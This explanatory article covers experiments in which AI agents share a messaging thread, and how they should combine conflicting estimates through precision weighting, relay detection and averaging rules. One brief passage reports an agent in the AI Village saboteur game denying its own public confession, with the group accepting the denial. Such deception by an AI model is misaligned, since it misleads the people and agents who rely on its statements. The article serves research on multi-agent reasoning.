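# Messaging threads between AI agents as experiments on how they combine conflicting estimates

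## What is a messaging thread test bed, and why build one?

A messaging thread test bed is a simulated team channel in which researchers study how AI agents handle conflicting information. The researchers put several agents in the channel, give each one different information about the same question, and withhold the correct answer. The agents post, read each other's messages, and post again. The researchers then compare each agent's messages and conclusions with what the information supported.

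An agent here is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that reads messages, keeps some memory and posts or acts on its turn. The thread is the ordered record of messages that the agents in a channel can read and add to. A private signal is information about the true answer that one agent has and the others lack. One experiment in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) has all of these parts. Three agents each receive a reading about a machine's state from their own sensor, which is right 70% of the time. All three also see the result of one shared inspection. The sensor readings are the private signals, and the machine's state is the ground truth, the correct answer that the experimenter knows and hides from the agents. Because the researchers set the probabilities used to generate the cases, they could also calculate exactly what a perfect reasoner would have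 predicted from the same readings.

An agent's estimate is the number, probability or option it currently gives as its answer. A relay is a message that passes on another agent's estimate or evidence without adding new evidence.

### Agents that share a channel

Channels of this kind now exist in workplaces. In August 2026 Slack, the workplace messaging company, launched Slack Code, which places coding agents from several firms in channels that a whole team can read. Slack's pitch, as Nuñez (2026) reports in *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal*, is that most work with coding agents has so far happened between one person and one agent, where colleagues cannot see it. On its help page, Slack advises people to start a conversation with an agent as they would with another teammate. But Qadri and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, followed a permanent agent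 "teammate" through several teams at a large technology company and found that it disturbed the unspoken rules by which people worked together.

Agents that share a channel will disagree, often without any of them having made a mistake. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) opens with a team of agents that has to diagnose a system failure. One agent monitors the network logs, another the hardware sensors, and a third the software exceptions. Each may name a different cause even if it reports its own data faithfully. An agent that must give a diagnosis then has to decide how much weight to give each report, usually without access to the data behind it.

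Watching agents at work does not establish how well they combine conflicting estimates. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a game with secret saboteurs in the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents share a group chat, email and documents. One agent admitted in the public chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having done so. Another agent produced the timestamped logs, but the group still accepted the denial, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information. Kozobarich comments that when several agents converge on an interpretation, the convergence "begins to feel like evidence". That is plausible, but the Village is a field site, as Kozobarich stresses, and nobody there fixed in advance what each agent knew. Li and colleagues point out that researchers can hardly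 tell whether discussion made a group more accurate than its members unless they control who holds which information and know the right answer.

Conflicts of interest also make it hard to tell why a group of agents failed. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) found that groups in four simulated environments did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Those agents had to share things like a computing budget or the money for a food order, so they could have failed because their users wanted different things or because they pooled their information badly. In a thread about a factual question, all the agents are trying to find the same number, and they differ in what they have seen.

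### Five forecasts of one number

Suppose that a company wants to know how many support tickets (requests for help from customers) will arrive next week. Five agents post forecasts in a channel, in this order:

| Agent | What the agent has | What it posts |
|---|---|---|
| A | the ticket log | 100 (standard error 10) |
| B | a customer survey | 140 (standard error 20) |
| C | B's post | 140 |
| D | B's post | 140 |
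| E | last year's calendar | 110 (standard error 20) |

The standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimate. If errors follow a bell curve, the true number lies within one standard error of the estimate about two times in three. That range is 90 to 110 tickets for A's log and 120 to 160 for B's survey.

C and D have no source of their own. They post 140 after reading B, and neither names B. Both posts are therefore relays, but their wording doesn't show it. A newcomer to the channel finds five messages under five names, and three of the messages give 140. A, which has the most precise source, has posted 100, and only E's estimate is close to that. What should the newcomer forecast? What should A do on its next turn, now that most of the channel disagrees with it?

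If the group settles on 140 tickets and 100 arrive, the error could have several causes. A test bed is worth building because it lets researchers distinguish between them.

The agents may have failed to disclose what they had. E, for example, might have kept the calendar to itself after seeing three posts at 140. *TeamGym* (2026), a set of team decisions from law, finance, medicine and software engineering, isolates this failure by comparing a single model that has all the decisive facts with a team that has the same facts split among its members. The difference in performance measures what the team loses in communication. In another version, the members must find their facts inside longer source documents, so that a fact nobody noticed is not counted as a fact nobody shared. Disclosure also depends on agents asking for what they lack. In *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information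 Gathering*, Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme built synthetic organisations of 2 to 20 users in which an agent has to work out who might hold the missing information and then question them.

Even when agents have shared all their information, an agent can give its peers' estimates too much or too little weight. An agent's weight on peers is how far it moves from its first estimate toward its peers' estimate, as a fraction of the distance between the two. If A starts at 100, its peers say 140 and A ends at 120, its weight on peers is one half. A researcher can measure this using scripted peers, whose messages the researcher writes in advance, so that every tested agent reads the same opposing messages. Live peers, which are running agents themselves, make the exchange more natural but the results harder to compare.

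Relaying a message can also remove information. B's post gave a number, a source and a standard error, but C's version keeps only the number. This loses the provenance, the record of where a statement originated and who passed it on. A researcher can rerun the thread with one change, having C write that B's survey gives 140. If readers reach a different forecast, the difference comes from naming the source.

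Relaying can be studied in a single message, but studying how errors spread requires looking at the whole group. If B's survey was faulty, three posts already depend on it, and any agent that takes its number from C or D will add a fourth. The experimenter can plant an error in one private signal and record how many agents end up holding it, how many turns that takes, and whether a correct post from A stops it.

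### Where the method comes from

Psychologists designed most parts of this experiment for people. The scripted peer goes back to the 1950s. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, sat seven to nine students in a room and asked them to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. All but one were following a script, and on 12 of the 18 trials the scripted students all gave the same wrong answer. People who judge such lines without group pressure are wrong less than 1% of the time. Asch's 123 subjects went along with the majority's error in 36.8% of their choices, though about a quarter of them never did. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, applied the design to language models. Six scripted peers answer a question, and the tested agent answers last. In some versions, the peers have first built up a record of being right or wrong.

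Asch's subjects could see the right answer, so every concession was a mistake, whereas Agent A cannot see next week's tickets and may be right to move some way towards B. A thread experiment therefore needs a calculation of how much yielding the evidence justifies. The interviews Asch held after the trials are closer to the ticket puzzle than the trials were. Many of the subjects who had gone along told him they suspected the others were "sheep" following whoever spoke first. They had yielded even though they thought the majority's answers might reflect only one person's judgement.

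The private signal, as used with groups of agents today, comes mostly from *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985). In that study, groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. One candidate had eight good points and each rival had four. In some groups, everyone read the full profiles. In others, each member read all four of the strongest candidate's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, though the group together held all eight. Of the groups with full profiles, 83% chose the strongest candidate, compared with 18% of those with split profiles. This was the original hidden profile task, in which the shared facts favor a wrong option and members must pool their private facts to see the right one.

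Stasser and Titus used "best" to mean the candidate whom the group's combined information favoured, without claiming that this choice was correct. In the ticket thread, we can likewise compare a group's forecast with the best one that anyone could make from the log, the survey and the calendar, or with the number of tickets that arrive. Even that best forecast may miss the actual number, and a group that misses for that reason has done nothing wrong.

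The use of numerical estimates comes from a third line of work, on the wisdom of crowds. Its founding case is a contest at a country fair to guess the weight of an ox. The average guess, from data published in 1907, was very close to the true weight. The usual explanation, which *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* repeats, is that errors cancel in the average when people err independently and miss on both sides of the truth. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested what happens when people stop being independent. They asked 144 students in Zurich questions such as how long the border between Switzerland and Italy is, and paid them for coming close. Each student answered every question five times, and between answers saw either nothing, the average of their group of twelve, or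 everybody's estimates. Seeing other people's estimates made the students' answers more alike and the students more confident, but it didn't make the group significantly more accurate.

In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 people. They found that the effect of seeing other people's estimates depends on how centralised the network is, in combination with how the initial estimates are distributed, so it would be premature to conclude that people should not look at each other's estimates. A thread experiment therefore has to report both who could read whose messages and what everyone's initial estimates were.

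*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) brought language models into these experiments. Several copies of a model answer a question separately. The researchers then paste the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt (its input text) and ask for an updated response. Most of their tests used three agents and two rounds. On sums with six two-digit numbers, the ChatGPT of the time was right 67.0% of the time alone, 69.0% with a majority vote among three copies and 81.8% after debate. Voting alone added little, so most of the gain came from reading the other answers. Du and colleagues also noticed that the models were "agreeable", and that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

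### What a thread adds to a debate prompt

In these debates, every agent sees the same question, and in an arithmetic problem the question contains all the information needed to answer it. If two copies disagree, at least one has made a mistake, which the other may find by checking the working. By contrast, A cannot find out what is wrong with B's survey by thinking harder about the ticket log. Private signals alone don't require a thread, since a researcher could also paste them into a debate prompt, but a thread adds other features of teams that debate rounds mostly lack.

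One difference is the order in which agents answer and read. In a debate, all the agents answer before any of them reads the others' answers, but in a channel one agent posts first and others can read that post before answering. C and D copied B's number partly because B had already posted it. If they had checked the channel before then, they would have seen only A's 100.

A thread also shows who wrote each post, whereas the debate prompt describes the pasted text only as solutions "from other agents". This matters because a reader may know that A keeps the ticket log or that B's last survey was far off. Names can also mislead a reader into thinking there were three surveys when three agents post estimates from the same one.

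Agents in a channel seldom see all of its messages. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) compares several delivery rules for a team of three agents. Under one rule, the agents exchange no messages. Under another, each agent's output goes to both teammates, but an agent's next prompt includes only the last four messages it received. If the ticket thread had that limit, a sixth agent that joined after E posted would read 140, 140, 140 and 110. It would not see A's post, which has the most precise source in the channel, or any sign that the post existed.

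When agents see only part of a thread, they depend on others to relay the posts they cannot read. An agent's own memory can also act as a relay. Agents in the AI Village condense their recent work into a memory file after every 40 actions, and Kozobarich reports that after enough summaries only the conclusion remains. A forecast of 100 that gives a standard error of 10 and cites a log by name can be reduced to "about 100" a week later.

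The last addition is a record, kept for the experimenter, of who read what. Asch had to ask people afterwards why they had yielded. Someone who runs a thread can save every prompt and check whether B's 140 was in front of C when C wrote 140. The experimenter can also check the saved prompts for leaks. In the study of delivery rules, the researchers searched the 312 parts of the agents' prompts for the fact sentences used in scoring and found none. A saved prompt shows only that the text was there, and C might have arrived at 140 without it. To find out, the experimenter can delete B's post, run C's turn again and see what number C gives.

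## What should an agent conclude from conflicting estimates?

The newcomer to the ticket thread should forecast about 108 tickets, with a standard error of about 8. C and D only relayed B's number, so their messages don't change the forecast. A's estimate affects it most because A has the most precise source.

### Weighting estimates by their precision

Take A and B alone first. The newcomer can mix their numbers, giving B a weight of w and A the remaining 1 − w. If neither source tends to run high or low (statisticians call such estimates unbiased), every mixture is right on average, and the mixtures differ only in how far they typically miss. The usual measure of this is the variance, the square of the standard error, which is 100 for A's log and 400 for B's survey. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the mixture is

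(1 − w)² × 100 + w² × 400

The variance is smallest when w is one fifth, which gives a forecast of 108 with a variance of 80, lower than A's 100. So a source with twice the standard error of the best one is still worth including if it gets a small weight. A plain average of the two would have a variance of 125, so a newcomer who used it would have done better to ignore B.

A's weight is four times B's because B's variance is four times A's. For any number of independent, unbiased estimates, the best weighted average weights each one in proportion to its precision, which is one over its variance. The precision of that average is the sum of the individual precisions.

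With E included, the precisions are 0.01 for A and 0.0025 each for B and E, which add up to 0.015. A therefore gets two thirds of the weight, and B and E get a sixth each. The forecast is 108.3, and its standard error is the square root of 1/0.015, or 8.2.

The same calculation gives A's next estimate. Its peers' two real sources average 125, and A should move a third of the way there from 100. A's and E's numbers, weighted by precision, average 102, and B should move five sixths of the way there from 140. Both end at 108.3. An experimenter who counted every large move toward the peers as a failure would wrongly count B's correct update as one.

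This reasoning assumes that the newcomer starts with a flat prior, meaning that before reading the thread it thought no number of tickets more likely than any other. If it knew that weekly totals usually fall around 90, with a typical spread of 20, it could treat that knowledge as a fourth source, and the forecast would drop to 105.7. It should count that knowledge only once, though. If A, B and E had each already blended the same 90 into their posts, the newcomer would be counting it again. This could easily happen among agents that run on one language model. Bara (2026) points out in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that a model's training can carry information about the answer that no source in the thread records.

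The calculation also assumes that the errors of A, B and E are independent. A public holiday that none of the three allowed for would shift all their errors in the same direction, and the real standard error would then be larger than 8.2.

### What the copies do to the forecast

A newcomer who takes the five posts for five sources can go wrong in several ways.

| Method | Forecast | Standard error the newcomer would report | Actual standard error |
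|---|---|---|---|
| Three sources, weighted by precision | 108.3 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Five posts, weighted by precision | 116.3 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Five posts, plain mean | 126 | 8.2 | 12.8 |

In the plain mean, B's survey has three fifths of the weight, so three fifths of any error in it carries into the forecast. The result is less reliable than A's post alone, which has a standard error of 10. Weighting by precision limits the damage because the copies have B's low precision, but B still gets three eighths of the weight instead of the correct one sixth. The newcomer would also report a smaller standard error than the correct calculation gives, even though the copying has made the forecast less reliable.

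Three of the five posts give B's number, 140, so the median of the posts is 140 whatever A and E post, and its standard error is B's own, 20. People often recommend the median because one wild number can't move it far, but it doesn't protect against a number that makes up most of the posts. The median of the three sources is 110, which is close to the ideal.

### Estimates that share part of their error

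C and D repeated B's number exactly. More often, estimates overlap only in part, for example because two analysts worked from the same survey but interpreted it separately. Suppose that n estimates have the same variance v, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of r, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. Adding up the estimates adds n variances and n(n − 1) shared terms of size rv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their mean:

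v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Independent estimates would have given v/n. The group is therefore worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates, a number called the effective sample size. Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.7. A hundred are worth 3.26, and no number of them is worth more than 3.33, because the shared part of the error never averages out.

The formula comes from survey sampling. Bara shows that it is exact when several agents read one source, each adds its own reading error, and all the errors follow bell curves. The correlation, r, is then the share of an estimate's variance that comes from the source. Suppose the survey's variance is 400, with 300 coming from which customers happened to answer and 100 from B's interpretation of their answers. If C and D had each interpreted the survey afresh, r would be 0.75 and the three posts together would be worth 1.2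 surveys, so an agent that discards every later post from a known source also loses a little information. If the agents run on the same model and tend to misread the survey in the same way, the gain shrinks further. When Bara pooled 32 readings of one memo by a small language model as if they were independent, intervals meant to contain the truth 95% of the time did so 26% of the time.

When errors are correlated, a weaker source can also add nothing to a stronger one. If the errors in A's log and B's survey had a correlation of 0.5, the best weighted average of the two would give the survey no weight, even though neither agent had copied the other.

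### When agents keep averaging

In a long thread, agents revise their estimates after reading others that have already been revised. An ideal reasoner would work out every route by which an estimate could have reached it. For large networks, that demand "strains credibility", according to *Consensus and Disagreement* (Banerjee and Compte, 2022), so theorists often study simpler rules.

The best-known rule is DeGroot's, from a 1974 paper. In every round, each agent replaces its estimate with a weighted average of the estimates it reads, usually including its own, using the same weights each time. If every agent's estimate can reach every other agent through some chain of readers, the estimates normally converge on a single weighted average of the first estimates. An agent's influence is the weight of its first estimate in that average. An agent has a lot of influence if influential agents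 give its estimates a lot of weight.

If all five agents in the ticket thread average all five posts equally, they reach 126 after one round and stay there. B's survey has an influence of 0.6, and further discussion doesn't correct this. Banerjee, Breza and colleagues studied a version of the rule in which many agents start with no information, as C and D did, in *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2019). They found that an agent's influence is essentially proportional to the number of uninformed agents who first hear the news through it. In a 2016 draft of the paper, they constructed networks in which a single agent's signal usually determines everyone's final belief.

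The rule can also lead agents to the ideal forecast. Suppose only A, B and E take part, and in each round A moves a tenth of the way toward the average of the other two, while B and E each move four tenths of the way. All three end at the ideal, 108.3. None needs to know the others' standard errors, because each sets its speed according to the precision of its own source. Banerjee and Compte find that the DeGroot rule can achieve this in general, as long as messages arrive without error.

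The effective sample size measures how well a group uses its members' information. If the first estimates are independent and equally precise, it is one over the sum of the squared weights they receive in the final number. Five equal weights give an effective sample size of 5. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, as in the ticket thread, would give 2.3 if the three sources were equally precise. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this measure for groups of language models in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*. They argue that agents take in only part of what they are shown, so knowing who receives whose messages isn't enough to determine the weights.

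Adding agents does not necessarily raise the effective sample size. For example, a coordinator might read everyone while each of the other agents reads only itself and the coordinator. If they all average what they read with equal weights, then with 100 agents the coordinator's influence is about a third and the effective sample size is 8.5. With a million agents, the coordinator's influence is still about a third, and the effective sample size is just below 9.

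Golub and Jackson (2010) showed more generally, in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, that a large group following the DeGroot rule converges to the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks toward zero as the group grows. Otherwise, that member's private error keeps some weight in the final answer, however large the group becomes. When all attention is mutual and everyone weights their neighbours equally, an agent's influence is its share of all the links in the network, so the condition holds if no agent keeps a fixed share as the group grows. The condition assumes that the first estimates are independent and right on average. Golub and Jackson also found that how fast a group converges is in general unrelated to how accurate it becomes, so a channel may settle on an inaccurate estimate, such as 126, in one round.

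The Friedkin-Johnsen rule differs from DeGroot's in that each agent stays tied to its first estimate. Its next estimate is

(1 − λ) × its first estimate + λ × the weighted average of what it now reads

where λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.8 and A, B and E give equal weight to all three current estimates, they settle at 113.3, 121.3 and 115.3 and never agree. Under the DeGroot rule with the same equal weights, all three would hold 116.7.

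Banerjee and Compte show that this lasting disagreement protects agents against errors in transmission. If every agent reads the channel's average as one ticket higher than it is, the DeGroot rule makes the whole group's estimates rise by a ticket each round, without limit, because each agent's misreading feeds into what the others read next. With λ at 0.8, the rise stops at four tickets. In Banerjee and Compte's model, agents who choose their own rule follow DeGroot's only if transmission is perfect. With any error, they do better to keep some weight on their first signal in every round. They still put less weight on it than would be best for the group, partly because they ignore the errors they pass on to others. An agent that refuses to converge fully may therefore be behaving sensibly, particularly in a channel where others paraphrase and summarise its posts.

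### Why agreement is not enough

Averaging rules move an agent's estimate toward a peer's, whereas an ideal reasoner treats the peer's estimate as evidence about what the peer has seen. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two such reasoners start with the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event (their posteriors) are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal, however different the information behind them. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

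Common knowledge is a strong requirement. Aumann gives an example in which two people know each other's probabilities and still differ, because one of them can't be sure what the other knows. Two agents who trust each other and exchange posts directly come close to having common knowledge. In a channel where each agent sees only the last few messages, no agent can be sure which posts the others have read.

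The theorem also doesn't explain how to reach agreement, or whether the agreed number is any good. Aumann gives the example of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely at the start. One person has seen a single toss land heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other has seen a single toss land tails and says 1/3. If each knows the other saw one toss, they can infer the results from each other's estimates, and both move to 1/2. But someone who has seen three heads and one tail would also say 2/3, and someone who has seen one head and three tails would also say 1/3. If the first person has seen one toss and the second has seen four, the right answer from all five tosses is 3/7. The stated probabilities are the same in every case, so they don't show how much evidence each person has.

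Ideal reasoners can often recover the information missing from each other's estimates by continuing to talk. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that two people with a common prior and a finite number of possible observations will agree after exchanging their probabilities a finite number of times. They may first repeat the same conflicting probabilities for many rounds, while each learns from the other's not changing theirs. The probability they agree on can still differ from the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence.

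*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives a simple case that can be adapted to a machine with two switches. The machine has a fault if exactly one switch is on. Each agent sees a different switch, and each switch is as likely to be on as off. Both agents therefore put the probability of a fault at 50%. They agree from the start and could repeat that estimate forever, although together they have enough information to be certain whether there is a fault.

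Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare, in that nearly any small change to the probabilities removes them. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the discussion forum LessWrong explains why with a dice example. Two people each roll a die in secret and state the probability that both rolled the same number. With fair dice, each says one sixth and reveals nothing. If the dice are slightly uneven, so that a six comes up 17.0% of the time and every other face a little less, then saying "17.0%" reveals a six. However, agents in a channel are likely to round, and rounding to whole percentages removes most of this information, since the six faces in the review's example then all give 16% or 17%.

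Frongillo and colleagues identified a condition under which agreement does imply accuracy. The signals must be substitutes, meaning that each is worth less to someone who already has the other. The ticket sources behave this way. B's survey cuts the variance by 200 for someone who has only E's calendar, but by only 13 for someone who also has A's log. (The formal condition is stricter, as it must also hold after any partial exchange.) The switches are the opposite, since each observation is useless without the other. Agreement among agents is therefore better evidence of accuracy when they hold several rough measurements of one quantity than when they hold observations that are useful only in combination.

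Agents also need to know how their peers' messages were produced. In *Agreement and Statistical Efficiency in Bayesian Perception Models*, Deshpande, Mossel and Sohn (2023) analysed two agents who each see one toss of a coin with unknown bias, then send each other heads-or-tails messages drawn at random according to the sender's current belief. If both understand this process, they reach the best estimate the two tosses allow. If each mistakes the other's messages for new tosses of the coin, they still come to agree, but become certain of an essentially random value for the bias. Deshpande and colleagues offer this as an abstract model of language models that mistake each other's output for new data.

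### When the thread leaves out what the calculation needs

The figure of 108.3 depends on knowing that C and D copied B, which neither disclosed. Bara proves that, in general, no method can make up for this missing information from the posts alone. For example, suppose a yes-or-no question has even odds, and two reports that are each right 70% of the time both give the answer yes. The probability of yes is 70% if the second report is a copy of the first and 84.5% if it is independent. The text is the same in both cases, so any single answer based on it must be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

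An agent can still weigh the possibilities. In an example from the LessWrong review, two people have each seen a coin land heads and are each 90% sure that it favours heads, but neither knows whether they saw the same toss. The right answer is 90% if they did and about 99% if they didn't. If both cases are equally likely, an ideal reasoner would be 94% sure.

In the ticket thread, C and D both reported exactly 140. If they had run their own surveys with a standard error of 20, each would have had at most a 2% chance of getting that number. Even if everyone rounds to the nearest ten, the chance is at most one in five for each, or about one in 25 for both. Copying is the better explanation, but the posts can't prove it, and independent work can also produce similar wording or numbers. A newcomer that still considers copying and separate surveys equally likely should forecast 112, with a standard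 error of 8.6. This standard error is larger than it would be under either explanation alone, because the newcomer doesn't know which is true.

An agent that lacks information about an estimate should usually ask for it rather than guess. If the newcomer asks C and D where their 140s came from, the answers will move its forecast to 108 or to 116. Some answers can change the forecast more than others. Suppose that B and E had left out their standard errors. If E's were anywhere from 10 to 40, the forecast would stay between 108 and 109, because E's number is close to the average. The same range for B would put the forecast anywhere from 104 to 119, so an agent that can ask only one of them should ask B.

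Sometimes an agent can't find out how far its sources overlap. C may have lost the source when it condensed its memory, or may have an interest in appearing independent. Even a full record of sources can't rule out a common cause that nobody recorded, like the holiday. Bara recommends the conservative methods engineers use to combine sensor readings when the overlap is unknown. They report only as much precision as would be justified under any possible correlation. For a single number like the ticket count, the cautious choice is to keep the most precise estimate, A's 100, with its standard error of 10. This discards any new information from B and E, so it makes sense only when an agent has no idea how far the sources overlap.

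An agent's answer should therefore be judged by what the agent could see. An agent whose window begins after A's post can do no better than 125, with a standard error of 14, even if it recognises both copies. Its answer differs from 108.3 because of how the channel delivered messages, but someone reading only the transcript might not be able to tell this from poor reasoning. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved that any finite conversation, however odd it sounds, is rational given some set of private information.

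## How is such a thread built and scored?

To build a thread, a researcher must choose the question, the information each agent gets, whose messages each agent can read, and which agent gives the final answer. These choices determine which mistakes the researcher can detect.

### The question and the private signals

Ground truth is easiest to work with when the experimenter generates it. For the ticket thread, the experimenter draws a true number of tickets, say 112, and creates each private signal by adding a random error whose standard deviation equals the source's standard error. The experimenter can then calculate the ideal estimate exactly and rerun the thread with new numbers. Real questions are more natural, but a model may know the answer from its training, and nobody can calculate exactly which estimate the clues support.

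The cases must also be ones where a poor method gives a poor answer. In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (2026), live agents estimate how many workers each shift needs. For some roles, averaging the first estimates already comes close to the right answer, so agents could do well without understanding each other's reasons. For others, every fact shifts demand in the same direction, and the right answer lies outside the range of the first estimates. Suppose the ticket agents all start from 100, and each has information about a different event that will bring 20 more tickets. Each forecasts 120, but with three agents the right answer is 160. Agents should add up the effects of separate facts like these but average noisy measurements, and a thread can test whether they distinguish the two cases.

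The experimenter then decides how to divide the information. *Silo-Bench* (2026) splits the data for a computation among the agents, gives them no roles and lets them organise their own communication. Across 54 configurations, agents found suitable patterns of communication but still failed to compute correctly. The experimenter can also give two agents the same fact to test for double counting. The staffing study includes a duplicate contract, which the ideal answer counts once. Each fact in that study also contains a distinctive number, so the researchers can search the public messages for that number to check whether the agent holding the fact disclosed it.

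### Scripted and live peers

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) uses a common scripted design. A model answers alone, reads six simulated peer responses and answers again. The first answer lets the researchers tell whether the model switched to its peers' answer or already held it. They compare cases where the peers are all correct, all wrong or divided. If the peers were always wrong, a model that always ignored them would get full marks.

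Changing the number of peers also changes the length of the prompt. Weng and colleagues avoided this by always showing six peers and varying how many of them agreed.

A model may also change its answer for reasons unrelated to its peers. Repeating a claim can sway a model even when the prompt attributes it to nobody, so *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) argues for a control with no speaker. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses two other controls, which keep the instruction to consider what team members said but replace the peer responses with either the agent's own previous answer or shuffled responses to different questions. If A moves from 100 to 105 tickets after rereading only its own answer, the experimenter shouldn't attribute that change to B.

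Live peers, unlike scripted ones, can answer questions and change their minds. But one unusual early message can change the rest of the thread, so the researcher needs more runs to see a pattern. As a compromise, the researcher can record live agents once and show the same messages to every tested agent.

### Who reads whom, and when

In a chain, A might be able to write only to B, and B only to E. Researchers usually compare a chain with a hierarchy, in which some agents report to others, and with an open layout, in which every agent reads all the others' messages.

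Many experiments run in rounds, as debates do, with nobody posting first, so they are a poor way to study how C and D came to copy B. Free posting is closer to a real channel, but the agents may hardly talk to each other. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), agents could message anyone on their team, but the workers sent their lead 6.8 to 14.2 messages per task and each other at most 0.7. An instruction to treat the others as collaborators raised that figure only to 1.0. A researcher who finds little peer influence in a free channel should first check whether the peers exchanged any messages.

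### What each message shows

A post can carry a name, a role, a confidence score or a record of past accuracy. To measure the effect of a label, the experimenter needs the same post without it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) starts with seven wrong peers known only as numbered participants and compares every identity label with that baseline. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) uses a prompt with a fictitious history in which peers endorsed one speaker. Some versions then introduce a second speaker who shares an irrelevant attribute with the first, the colour of their shirt. Giving the second speaker extra weight would be a mistake, but a forecaster's genuine record of accuracy does justify extra weight, so the experimenter has to include that record when calculating the ideal estimate.

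Messages can contain numbers, prose or both. In the staffing study, peers receive an agent's estimates with its explanation, the estimates alone, or the estimates with a fixed sentence that contains no facts. The fixed sentence helps show whether the facts in an explanation matter or whether any accompanying text has the same effect. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* distinguishes three problems that can occur: the format loses information that the answer needs, the sender picks the wrong evidence, or the recipient misuses it. In one task, which resembles the machine with two switches, two agents each know one connector type and have to predict whether the connectors match. A format that allows only probabilities fails in this task because each agent can report only 50%.

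Numbers are easy to score, but researchers often use another language model to judge prose, and its errors can distort the result. If A writes "B's survey gives 140, which looks too high", a careless judge may record 140 as A's own claim. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* describes this problem and scores the errors an agent asserts separately from those it attributes to a teammate. With agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, letting every agent read the others' output lowered the rate of asserted errors and raised the rate of attributed ones, so a judge that merged the two could have hidden the improvement. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) tests whether a judge will rate an unchanged answer differently once it can see what the agent's peers said.

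### Who gives the group's answer

The group's answer can come from one agent, a vote or an average. With the five original ticket posts, taking the most common number gives 140 and a plain average gives 126, while a single agent that reads the thread could reach 108. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) reports that researchers have also weighted votes by each agent's stated confidence. In one comparison, this worked slightly better than an unweighted vote when the researchers first corrected the confidence scores for over- or underconfidence. An experimenter who saves every agent's final estimate can apply all these rules to the same runs and see how much the choice matters.

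### What to compare the group with

A group's error means little by itself, so the table gives four comparisons for a ticket thread in which A, B and E talk to each other. The typical errors are standard errors, and they assume that each agent reads its own source correctly.

| Comparison | Typical error | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with its own signal | 10 for A, 20 for B or E | Whether the agent gained from joining the group |
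| Independent estimates, plain average | 10 | What talking adds to simple pooling |
| One agent with all three signals | 8.2 at best | What the group loses by dividing the information |
| The ideal estimate | 8.2 | The total loss, including mistakes in reasoning |

A group with a typical error of 9 would have gained from talking, since pooling without talk gives 10. If a single agent with all three signals also had an error of 9, splitting up the information would not have increased the error, and the remaining gap to 8.2 would come from how the model weighs evidence.

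*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to treat the agent with all the information as an upper bound. Messages computed from a body of information cannot contain more information about the answer than the original does. This guarantees the bound only if the agent makes the best possible use of the text. A real model may overlook a fact in a long prompt that a teammate with a short one would have noticed. The single agent and the team should also get the same total budget of thinking tokens (the units of text a model writes while reasoning), because a team that writes five times as much may do better for that reason alone.

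### Debate compared with a vote

It is important to compare discussion with pooling answers without discussion, because discussion often gets credit for the effects of pooling. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave five copies of a small language model questions from seven benchmarks in arithmetic, medicine, logic and other subjects. The copies debated for two, three or five rounds, and a vote on the last round's answers usually determined the final answer. For comparison, the researchers also took a vote on the first answers, before any debate.

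| Model | One agent | Best of nine debate formats | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

On average, voting accounted for the whole gain over one agent, and debating first made the result worse. In the layout where a central agent combined the others' responses each round, both models did worse than a single copy.

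Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls. For example, an agent with six balls for the right answer and four for wrong ones answers correctly 60% of the time. It reads five answers (its own and four peers'), each also right 60% of the time, and adds a ball for each. On average, three of the new balls are for the right answer, which brings the total to nine out of fifteen, still 60%. The agent's belief is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. Individual debates may drift toward the truth or away from it, but the average agent gets no better. A vote improves on the average agent because the right answer only has to be more common than each wrong one.

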